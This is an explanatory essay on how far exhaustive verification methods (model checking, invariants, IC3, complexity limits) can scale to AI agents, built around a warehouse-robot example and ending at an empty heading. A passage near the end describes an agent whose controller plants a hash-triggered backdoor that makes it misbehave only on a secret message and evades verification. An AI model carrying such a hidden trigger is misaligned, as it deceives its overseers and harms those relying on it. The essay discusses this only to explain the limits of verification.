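# How far exhaustive verification can scale as AI agents grow more complex

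## What exhaustive verification means and what makes it grow

Exhaustive verification means showing, by search or proof, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. It began in the late 1960s, when computer scientists started to prove small programs correct by hand, and automatic methods followed in the early 1980s. Hardware makers and government agencies routinely relied on these automatic methods by the time Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis published *Model Checking*, the paper that marked their 2007 Turing Award.

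An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it over many steps. Examples range from a warehouse robot with a few hand-written rules to an AI system that browses the web and writes software. Verification is hard for capable agents, whose behaviour is learned and whose environment is open. Whether it can scale to them depends on how fast the number of cases grows as agents become more complex, and on whether the method has to check each case individually.

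### Testing and verification

Testing runs a system on some of its cases and checks the results. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra calculated how small a share of the cases that can be. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, testing them all would have taken 30,000 years. A machine that did a billion a second would finish in about seven months, but current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and 2¹²⁸ cases are still far too many to test. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". Instead of treating the multiplier as a black box, he proposed using its internal structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

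Programs with several processes are even harder to verify exhaustively. Lamport (1977) pointed out in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that processes running at their own pace can interleave in an enormous number of orders, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. The same problem arises when robots share a floor. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a model of several mobile robots and found rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can miss. Repeated simulations under matching conditions then confirmed these problems.

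### States, steps and requirements

Exhaustive verification must first define what counts as a case, usually with a transition system. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes the core of such a system as a set of states, a set of initial states, and a next-state relation. Each state assigns a value to every variable, and the next-state relation determines which states may follow any given state. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from an initial state.

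Suppose, for example, that robots move one cell at a time across a warehouse floor divided into cells. Before entering a neighbouring cell, a robot must reserve it, and it can hold only one reservation at a time. A controller grants the reservation only if no robot occupies that cell and no other robot has reserved it. When the robot moves, it occupies the new cell, gives up its reservation and frees its old cell. Each robot also has a battery flag, full or low, which may change at any moment. The requirement is that two robots never occupy the same cell.

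A specification is such a requirement written in a formal language, usually temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For robots A and B and a cell c, the requirement is written G ¬(A in c ∧ B in c), which means "it is always the case that A and B are not both in c".

The collision requirement is a safety property, which says that something will not happen. A liveness property says that something must happen, such as that every robot eventually reaches its destination. Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider made it exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. For a safety property, every execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy it. For a liveness property, every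 finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies it. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The liveness part is easy to forget, but without it a controller that never lets any robot move would count as correct, because it prevents all collisions.

### Search and its arithmetic

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of the specification. If the warehouse is reduced to a corridor of three cells, with robot A starting at the left end and robot B at the right, the robots' positions, reservations and battery flags can combine in 196 ways, including some that should never occur, such as both robots being in the middle cell. The search starts from the initial state, works out every step the rules allow, adds each new state to a list, and repeats this for the states on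 the list until it finds no new ones. It finds 28 states, and the robots don't share a cell in any of them, so the controller is correct for this corridor.

Now suppose the controller checks whether a robot is standing in a cell, but the programmer forgot to make it check for reservations. The search finds a collision four steps from the start: A reserves the middle cell, B reserves it too, A moves in, and B follows. A model checker prints this sequence as a counterexample, and Clarke and his co-authors report that some engineers use model checking solely for its counterexamples.

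The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Consider a warehouse floor of 100 cells with ten robots, where a model tracks only each robot's position and a battery flag with two values. Each robot has 100 × 2 = 200 possible conditions, so the fleet has 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, joint states. Enumerating them at a billion states a second would take about three million years, and actual tools are slower. In *The fast and the capacious*, Wijs and Osama (2024) reached 144 million states a second on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 million for an established tool on 32 ordinary processor cores. At their best speed, the enumeration would take more than twenty million years. The search would run out of memory long before then, because it has to store the states it has visited. At ten bytes a state, the full list would take up a trillion terabytes.

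Counting only reachable states reduces the total little. About 63 per cent of the joint states have the ten robots in ten different cells, and on an open floor the robots can get into nearly all of those arrangements. The count so far also leaves out the reservations that make the system safe. Each robot may hold no reservation, or one for any of up to four neighbouring cells, which multiplies the total by up to 5¹⁰, nearly ten million.

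Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Clarke and colleagues give the general form: n processes with m states each may have mⁿ joint states, and a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019) uses small numbers to show that the number of processes matters more than the number of states in each. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states per process gives about ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes gives 10²⁰. In the warehouse, doubling the size of the floor multiplies the number of states by about a thousand, while doubling the number of robots multiplies it by 10²³. In an experiment in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), the same growth kept a model checker from finishing its model of 90 robots within an hour.

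*Model Checking* estimates that enumerating states one by one may be adequate for systems of about a million states. Algorithms that process whole sets of states at once can handle many real designs with far more states, but complexity theory shows that no method avoids the state explosion in the worst case.

### Proof by invariant

Theorem proving derives the specification from a description of the system, using logical steps that a computer can check. The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a statement that is true in every state of every execution. To prove an invariant without visiting the states, a prover looks for an inductive invariant, which is true at the start and remains true after any step from a state where it is true. Lamport stresses that this must hold even for steps from states that no execution reaches.

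The obvious candidate for the warehouse's inductive invariant, "no two robots occupy the same cell", fails that last condition. Suppose A is in the middle cell of the corridor while B, at the right end, holds a reservation for that same cell. The robots occupy different cells, so the statement is true, yet B's next move makes it false. The controller never lets this situation arise, but the statement does not exclude it.

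A stronger invariant solves this problem. A robot claims a cell if it stands there or has reserved it, and the invariant is that no two robots claim the same cell. This is true at the start, when the robots stand in different cells and hold no reservations. The controller grants a reservation only for a cell that no robot claims, so the new claim is the only one on that cell. When a robot moves, it keeps its claim on the cell it enters and gives up its claim on the cell it leaves. A change of battery flag affects no claims. Since a robot claims the cell it stands in, no two robots can ever stand in the same cell.

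The whole proof fits easily on a page. It doesn't use the number 10²³, the number of robots or the shape of the floor, so the result holds for a thousand robots as well as for ten. Lamport's original example was equally general. He proved that, for buffers of every capacity, a producer never puts a message into a full buffer and a consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. The method also works when robots move continuously instead of from cell to cell. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a loop invariant to prove that a robot will not be moving at the moment of a collision, however many moving obstacles are around it.

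Someone still has to find the invariant. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that several computers use to agree whether to commit or abort a transaction. Its safety requirement has the same defect as the first attempt in the warehouse, and fixing it took eight more clauses. For protocols of this kind, they write, finding an invariant often takes experts weeks to months, while checking a candidate is easier. Something that is hard to find but easy to check, and that proves the property once found, is called a certificate.

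So the length of a proof depends on the argument, and can be much shorter or longer than you would expect from the size of the system. One very long example is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to pack spheres. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines in proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs and a computer checks them. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle.

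### What a verdict rests on

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can settle every property in its class. An exhaustive search of a finite model is both if it has enough time and memory, but shortcuts can remove these guarantees. Wijs and Osama mention a tool that covers very large state spaces by keeping only a compressed record of visited states. It can find violations, but it cannot detect that it has explored every reachable state, so a run without violations does not prove that none exist. Proof in practice tends to lack completeness rather than soundness, because a person who looks for an invariant for a month and finds none has not learned that the property is false.

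Even a sound method gives a verdict about a model. The trusted base is everything that must be right for that verdict to hold for the real system: the proof checker, the specification, and the model of the hardware and surroundings. Hales asks whether the proof checker Lean is reliable. For robots, the model is the more pressing worry. The warehouse proof treats a robot as a dot in a cell, so it would also hold for machines that stick out a metre on either side. Trinh and colleagues instead gave their robots rectangular outlines with a safety margin and counted any overlap as a collision. They also had to turn continuous movement into discrete steps and allow for laser scans that go out of date as the robot moves, so they required each action to last more than twice as long as the interval between scans. Any of these choices could be wrong without a tool detecting it. The same is true of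 the specification, and there is dispute over whether anyone can write an adequate one for a capable agent.

### What "complexity" can mean for an agent

The warehouse grew only in its number of robots and cells. Agents can become more complex in at least six ways, and different ways cause problems for different verification methods.

State explosion is the rapid growth in the number of states as state variables are added, and it makes verification by search harder. One extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. The warehouse proof, by contrast, needed only one sentence to handle the battery flag.

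Each added robot brings more variables, but the number of agents also raises the separate question of whether a property holds for any number of them. Checking two robots, then three, then four cannot answer this on its own. Kouvaros explains in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that the problem is undecidable in general, but many practical systems have a cutoff, a number of agents that is enough to check. In the experiment where the model checker failed at 90 robots, a tool that used a cutoff checked two robots in under a tenth of a second, which was enough to decide whether the property held for every number.

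Lines of code are a poor guide to the number of states. Two 32-bit integer variables take one line to declare and can hold 2⁶⁴ combinations of values. A long program does make the proof harder, because the proof must show that every operation that could break the invariant preserves it.

A neural network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed while the agent runs, so they add no states. The inputs are what make verification difficult. To verify a network that reads camera images, a tool must work out which outputs are possible for a whole region of images, which may contain infinitely many. A list of states or a short invariant like the one for the warehouse helps little with this, so researchers have developed specialised optimisation methods. Some of these give up completeness to handle larger networks, and may not return a verdict.

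The horizon is the number of steps for which the guarantee must hold. An inductive invariant covers all steps at once, so a longer horizon requires no extra computation. Invariants are harder to find once a neural network chooses the actions, and Kouvaros describes methods that check only a bounded number of steps. With these methods, a longer horizon requires more computation because each extra step adds another pass through the network to the problem.

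The last measure is the openness of the environment. Existing methods can handle some openness. Kouvaros, for example, reports procedures for systems that agents can join and leave at runtime. But a proof that an agent is safe always relies on a world model, a formal description of the environment, and an open environment contains things that the model leaves out. The model of Trinh and colleagues assumes that the floor map is known in advance, and it can represent a person who wanders in only as another moving obstacle. No comparable map exists for an agent that works on the internet. Openness makes the world model harder to write, and a tool's running time does not measure that difficulty.

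Verification therefore does not scale with agent complexity along a single curve, and the statement that a method "handles systems of size N" means little unless we know how size is measured. The ten-robot warehouse has 10²³ states, but its proof takes one paragraph. Replacing its controller with a neural network that grants reservations from a camera image leaves the robots and cells unchanged and may well shorten the code, but it invalidates the proof, which relied on a rule about claims that the network might not follow.

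## What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires, whichever method one uses. It shows that some questions about programs have no general method for answering them, and that others have only methods that may take exponentially long. Both results describe the hardest cases in a class, which a designer can often avoid, so they don't determine whether someone can verify a particular agent.

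### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof shows that any such method could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a method decides whether programs have property P, and suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks P. (If such a program has P, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let Y be a program that has P. To test whether program M halts on input x, we write a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then does whatever Y does. If M halts, the new program behaves exactly like Y, so it has P. If M runs forever, the new program runs forever without output, so it lacks P. Deciding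 whether the new program has P therefore decides whether M halts on x, which contradicts Turing's result.

The same trick works for agents. A warehouse controller could keep all robots still while it runs the program M, then send two robots into the same cell as soon as M halts. This warehouse is free of collisions if and only if M never halts.

But Rice's theorem only concerns a method that accepts any program, always answers and is always right. It doesn't apply to a verifier that may answer "don't know", or to one that only has to handle programs that are sure to halt. Lean and Rocq, for example, by default reject a function unless they can establish that it terminates. A programmer can also supply a proof with each program, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a search could settle every question about them. A machine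 with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and if it ever repeats one without outside input, it will loop forever. But even one megabyte is about eight million bits, which allows far too many states to search in practice.

A neural network that performs a fixed amount of arithmetic always halts, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to any single decision it makes. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent writes and runs programs, as coding agents do. A guard, which is a small component that checks or overrides the agent's actions, cannot correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones. It can refuse every program that comes without a proof of safety, but it will then also refuse some safe programs.

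### Systems made of components

Complexity theory classifies solvable problems by how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, however long that takes, and in EXPTIME if an algorithm can solve it in exponential time. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated quickly into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

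The complexity of model checking depends on what counts as the input. If the input is a full list of states and transitions, an algorithm can check a formula of the temporal logic CTL in time proportional to the length of the list times the length of the formula. CTL is a branching-time logic, which can express what happens in all possible futures or in at least one. But engineers describe a system as a set of communicating components, and the list of joint states may be exponentially longer than that description. If the input is this shorter description, even deciding whether the system can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete.

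The problem is in PSPACE because a search doesn't have to store the states it has visited, as Walter Savitch showed in 1970. To find out whether a system can get from state s to state t within a given number of steps, his algorithm tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks each half of the path in the same way. It only has to store the current chain of midpoints. For the ten-robot fleet, the chain has 77 levels and fits into a few kilobytes, but the search might take around 10¹⁸⁰⁰ steps.

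The problem is PSPACE-hard because small components can act as the memory of a computer. Each component holds one symbol and signals a neighbour when the computer's read-write head moves there. A row of n such components can carry out any computation that needs n memory cells, and it reaches a certain state exactly when the computation ends with "yes". A fast checker for all systems of components would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

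Checking what agents *could* do takes more computation than checking what a fixed program does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a group of agents has a strategy to achieve a goal whatever the other agents do. For systems described compactly as components, model checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete, even if every agent sees the whole state. Exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case because EXPTIME provably contains problems outside P, which nobody has proved of PSPACE.

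Most real agents have imperfect information, meaning that they see only part of the state. They have perfect recall if they can base each action on everything they have observed so far. With both, ATL model checking is undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine in every case whether two robots that each see only their own surroundings could together keep a third from ever reaching its destination. Teammates who see different things have to coordinate through what they remember, and a game can be designed to force their strategy to reproduce the run of a Turing machine step by step. The problem becomes decidable if each agent's choice may depend only on what it currently observes, because there are then finitely many strategies to try. It is also decidable if the robots' programs are given and finite, since the question is then ordinary model checking. The undecidability matters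 for a designer who wants a guarantee against any strategy that a team of other agents might adopt.

### Learned systems

Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero otherwise ("off"). Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region leads such a network to a forbidden output. We can easily check a suspected violation by running the network on that input, but finding one is hard because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. For any single pattern, the network is a linear function and standard methods find the answer quickly.

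The hardness proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron for the clause "a or b or c" computes max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. For "not c", 1 − c replaces c. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x the network adds the penalty x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can be zero if and only if the formula has a solution. The network needs one neuron per clause and two per variable, all in one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

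Deployed networks often use quantised arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a few bits. Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying the exact behaviour of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the requirement is written as operations on bits. The proof relies on bit widths that can grow very large while their description stays short, so the result is less of an obstacle for most actual networks. If the numbers have a fixed width of, say, eight bits, the search for violations is in NP, because one can check a proposed violating input by running the network on it.

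Transformers, the networks behind language models, read inputs of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer et al., 2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a sequence and classifies it, accepts any input. This holds for a class of encoders with expressive attention, even if the precision of their arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Therefore, no method can verify robustness for all such encoders. The problem is decidable and lies in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, if the encoders use fixed-width arithmetic and position signals that repeat periodically.

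A real language model has fixed-width arithmetic and a limit on its input, so a search could in principle cover every case, and the theorem on undecidability doesn't apply. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length, far too many to check one by one.

All these results concern a single pass through a network, but an agent acts repeatedly, and its actions change what it sees next. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) models an agent made of ReLU networks in an environment whose state consists of real numbers. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether the agent eventually reaches a given condition, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Verification against full CTL is therefore also undecidable.

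The proof builds a Turing machine from the state of the environment. One number encodes the tape to the left of the head in its digits, and another encodes the tape to the right. Moving the head shifts the digits, which takes only multiplication, addition and a choice between cases. The environment can do this arithmetic while the agent does nothing, or the agent's network can do it while the environment passes the numbers along. So even a small network can make the problem undecidable if it acts for an unlimited time on numbers of unlimited precision.

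Verification becomes decidable again when the property covers only a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues showed that verifying bounded CTL properties is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, so a proposed violation can be checked in exponential time. The number of possible histories can still grow quickly with the number of steps. If the environment can respond to each action in two ways, there are about a million histories after 20 steps. Even without a bound on steps, an inductive invariant can prove that an agent is safe. Undecidability only means that no algorithm is guaranteed to find such an invariant for every safe agent.

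### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't establish how long a problem takes to solve. If P equals NP, which remains open, all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques. Researchers have therefore relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c > 0 is a constant. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments as clauses get longer.

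Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation with a Lean proof on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon after. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

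The new algorithms can even count the solutions of a formula with n variables. The exponent of their running time is a constant times n · log log n / √(log n). The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which refutes ETH, but it does so extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, the factor is still about 0.97 for a million variables and about 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

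In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow lists some of the results that lost their support when ETH and SETH were refuted. ETH implied that finding the largest clique (a group of points that are all connected to each other) in a network of n points takes exponential time. It also implied that trying every group of k points is essentially the best way to find a clique of a given size k. SETH implied that comparing all pairs is nearly optimal for finding a pair of orthogonal vectors. Fortnow points out that these conclusions may still be true even though the hypotheses are false.

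Many of the lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form if one accepts the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves this hypothesis equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power n^(1−ε), for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent is still larger than n^0.99, for example, once n is large enough. The paper also shows how to transfer the bound to other problems through the usual translations from 3-SAT.

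Their method applies to neural network verification. The translation in the previous section turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with m + 2n neurons. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, then, no algorithm can verify all networks with N neurons in time 2 to the power N^0.99, up to a factor polynomial in the input size. Under ETH, the exponent had to grow in proportion to N. Lower bounds like these hold only for large enough N, but for a sense of scale, N^0.99 is about 871,000 when N is a million. An algorithm that took 2⁸⁷¹⁰⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ would still be far too slow to use.

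The refutation leaves most of the theory of verification unchanged. Neither the undecidability results nor the completeness results, which compare problems with one another, depended on ETH. The new algorithms also don't give a subexponential method for every problem in NP. Fortnow explains that for problems such as the travelling salesman, the translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that nothing is gained. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution has to be a connected part of a network. A natural translation of these problems needs on the order of n log n variables, and even this small increase cancels the algorithm's advantage.

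Bounded model checking, a common verification technique, encodes "the system can violate the requirement within k steps" as a formula and gives it to a SAT solver. The formula needs a separate copy of the system's variables for each step. Some systems with n bits of state only reach their first bad state after nearly 2ⁿ steps, so a formula that covers enough steps to catch any violation may be exponentially long in n.

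The algorithms are of no use to practical solvers, even on short formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated bound tries all assignments whenever the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every formula that fits in any computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, even with his improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best existing ones only once the formula has 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Better constants won't make it practical, because he also proves that, in his model of the running time, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat the existing ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

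Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. CDCL has no good worst-case guarantee, but it works well on many formulas from engineering because they have structure it can exploit. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method "will never beat" CDCL.

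### Does every safe system have a proof?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates building AI systems with proofs of safety, has argued that if a system has a safety property, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a formal proof of it exists. If he is right, verification only requires finding that proof, and better AI provers might eventually do that for any safe agent.

In 1929, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". By this theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But a safety property can hold for the actual system and fail in another structure that satisfies the same axioms, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof.

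Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 show that this happens. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from the axioms. One of them is the statement that the axioms are consistent. A warehouse controller could keep its robots still while it searches through all proofs from these axioms, and make two robots collide if it finds a contradiction. The robots never collide because the axioms are consistent, but this cannot be proved from the axioms. The completeness theorem still holds, because the axioms also fit structures with extra "numbers" larger than all ordinary ones, and in some of these structures the search finds a contradiction after a number of steps equal to one of the extra numbers.

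Turing's result leads to the same conclusion. If every safe program could be proved safe from some fixed set of true axioms, we could run any program while searching for a proof of its safety. An unsafe program would eventually do something unsafe, and for a safe one the search would eventually find the proof. This would decide safety for all programs, which is impossible. Stronger axioms can prove a particular controller safe, but there will always be another safe controller whose safety they can't prove.

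Omohundro's conclusion does hold for finite models, and we can show this without Gödel. The list of all reachable states is an inductive invariant, so it proves safety if none of those states is bad. This also covers any agent on a real computer if the world model is finite. But for the ten-robot warehouse, such a proof would be far too long to write down, unlike the proof about claims on cells.

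In practice, a proof of safety has to be short, and complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a short one always exists. If every safe system of components had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check quickly, safety would be in NP. Since the problem is also PSPACE-complete, NP would then equal PSPACE, which few complexity theorists believe. For ReLU networks, short proofs of safety in every case would imply that NP equals coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof, and most researchers doubt this as well. A violation in a network always has a short proof, namely the input that causes it, but the absence of violations may not have one. An AI prover may find proofs that people have missed for decades, but it can't find a short proof of safety for a system that has none.

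Omohundro himself makes a better argument for his programme, which is that complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident. Engineers who have made a system safe on purpose usually have a reason to believe it is safe, and someone can try to turn that reason into a formal proof.

### Worst cases and designed systems

The hardness proofs use systems that no engineer would build, such as a network that encodes a logic puzzle or a robot that simulates a Turing machine in the digits of its position. They rule out a method that is fast on every system, but they don't show how hard a typical system is to verify. Fortnow remarks that apart from breaking codes, it is becoming hard to name a practical task that would still need P = NP. The theory is therefore a weak objection to verifying designed systems. In the warehouse, for example, the designer chose the reservation rule that supplied the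 invariant.

A trained agent is usually designed neither to be as hard as possible to verify nor around an argument for its safety. Training rewards it for doing its task well, which a network can do without any structure that would allow a short proof. Designers can partly change this, for example by training a network together with a certificate or by choosing an architecture that is easier to analyse. How close ordinary trained networks come to the worst case is an empirical question, which experiments with verification tools can answer for particular networks and properties.

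People can also create hard cases deliberately. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string of bits, and is designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. Someone who controls an agent's code could make it misbehave only when the hash of a message equals a certain string. Anyone who knows such a message can trigger the misbehaviour, but everyone else would have to attack the hash function to find out whether one exists. A verifier can still refuse to approve this agent because it comes without a proof of safety. It can also refuse to approve a trained network that it can't analyse, but if that excludes most capable agents, their developers will have to do without its approval or build them differently.

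## How far automatic state search reaches in benchmarks

Since about 1990, model checkers have verified some systems with far more states than any computer could list. They do this by treating a huge set of states as one object, or by skipping states that can't change the verdict. The tools still fail on many tasks, and regular competitions record how many.

### Binary decision diagrams

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) reported in *Symbolic Model Checking* that published methods that list states one by one could handle at most about 10⁸ reachable states. Their own method verified models with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised this to 10¹²⁰. It stored a set of states as a formula that is true for exactly those states. In the ten-robot warehouse, for example, the formula "robot A's battery is low" represents half of all 10²³ states.

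They represented each formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure that Randal Bryant had developed in 1986. A BDD can be pictured as a tree that branches on each variable in a fixed order, after all identical subtrees have been merged and every branching point whose two branches lead to the same place has been removed. The BDD for the battery formula has a single branching point. For a given order, every formula has exactly one BDD, so a computer can tell immediately whether two sets of states are equal. Bryant's algorithms also combine BDDs with "and", "or" and "not" without expanding them into full trees.

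The search runs as it did for the three-cell corridor, except that each round handles a whole set of states. The tool combines the BDD for the states found so far with the BDD for the next-state relation to get all the successors of those states at once.

The order of the variables can decide whether this works. For the formula "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or ...", with 20 such pairs, the BDD has 42 nodes if each a comes directly before its b. If all the a's come before all the b's, it has 2,097,152, because the diagram needs a separate path for each combination of a's. Tools choose the order by rules of thumb, and *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest*, by Amat, Amparore and colleagues, still describes these rules as critical to efficiency. But Bryant proved in 1991 that the BDD for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order,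 so BDDs can't settle Dijkstra's question about the multiplier for long numbers.

### Bounded model checking

In 1999 Armin Biere and colleagues proposed using SAT solvers in place of BDDs. If I describes the initial states, T the allowed steps and B the bad states, the system can reach a bad state within k steps exactly when this formula has a solution:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ ... ∨ B(sₖ))

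For the warehouse controller that ignores reservations, the formula has no solution for k = 3 but has one for k = 4, which describes the collision.

Bounded model checking never has to represent the full set of reachable states, so it finds faults in designs whose BDDs don't fit in memory. It is less useful when the controller is correct, because the formula for a fault within k steps then has no solution for any k, and each negative result rules out faults only up to that k. Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck added an induction step in 2000. If no bad state occurs in the first k steps, and no run of k consecutive safe states can lead to a bad state, then no bad state ever occurs. For some systems, however, k has to be impractically large.

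### IC3

Aaron Bradley's algorithm IC3 (2011), also called property-directed reachability (PDR), builds an inductive invariant using many small SAT queries, each covering one step. It maintains sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the initial states, and each later set Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps, and usually others too. A list of clauses describes each set, and adding a clause makes the set smaller. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of them, so their clauses form an inductive invariant.

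The model of the warehouse corridor's middle cell is small enough to work through by hand. Four yes-or-no variables record whether each robot, A and B, is in the cell and whether each has reserved it. All four start as "no", and a robot can reserve the cell only while they are all "no". A robot with a reservation can enter, which uses up the reservation, and a robot in the cell can leave. A state is bad if both robots are in the cell.

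IC3 starts with all safe states in F₁ and looks for one that can step to a collision. It finds the state in which A is in the cell and B has reserved it. The initial state can't lead there in one step, so IC3 may exclude the state it found from F₁. Because no robot can be in the cell after one step, IC3 generalises this exclusion to the clause "A is not in the cell", and soon adds the same clause for B. No state in F₁ can then step to a collision.

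F₂ also starts with all safe states, and IC3 finds the same dangerous state there. This time the dangerous state has a predecessor in F₁, the state in which both robots have reserved the cell. The initial state can't lead to that predecessor, so IC3 adds "A and B have not both reserved the cell" to F₁. The dangerous state then has no predecessor in F₁, so IC3 adds the clause "A is not in the cell while B has reserved it" to F₂. It adds the mirror-image clause in the same way.

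IC3 then tests which clauses still hold after another step. "A is not in the cell" doesn't, since a robot with a reservation can enter. The clause about two reservations does, so IC3 copies it to F₂. Every clause of F₂ now holds after any step from F₂, so F₃ equals F₂ and the search ends. Together with the requirement, the clauses state that two robots never claim the cell at once. A person had to think of this invariant in the first section, but IC3 found it without being given a definition of a claim.

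For ten robots and 100 cells, the fleet has up to 10³⁰ states, counting reservations, but the same invariant consists of 18,000 short clauses, four for each of the 45 pairs of robots in each cell. IC3 fails when no invariant of manageable size exists in its language, or when it generalises badly and has to exclude states almost one by one. It has nevertheless become the leading method for hardware. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) describes rIC3, which won the main hardware competition in 2024 and 2025, as a strong recent implementation of IC3.

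### Partial-order reduction

Suppose ten robots in different parts of the warehouse each make one move. They can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states but all end in the same one. Partial-order reduction explores only one of these orders, which passes through 11 states. Antti Valmari, Patrice Godefroid and Pierre Wolper developed such methods around 1990.

The tool has to make sure the skipped orders don't matter. No move may enable, block or change the effect of another, the requirement must not depend on the states in between, and the search must not put off any robot's move forever. As Burch and colleagues point out, the method only deals with the interleaving of independent actions. It doesn't help with a synchronous circuit, where all components change together at each clock tick.

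### Why the number of states is a poor measure

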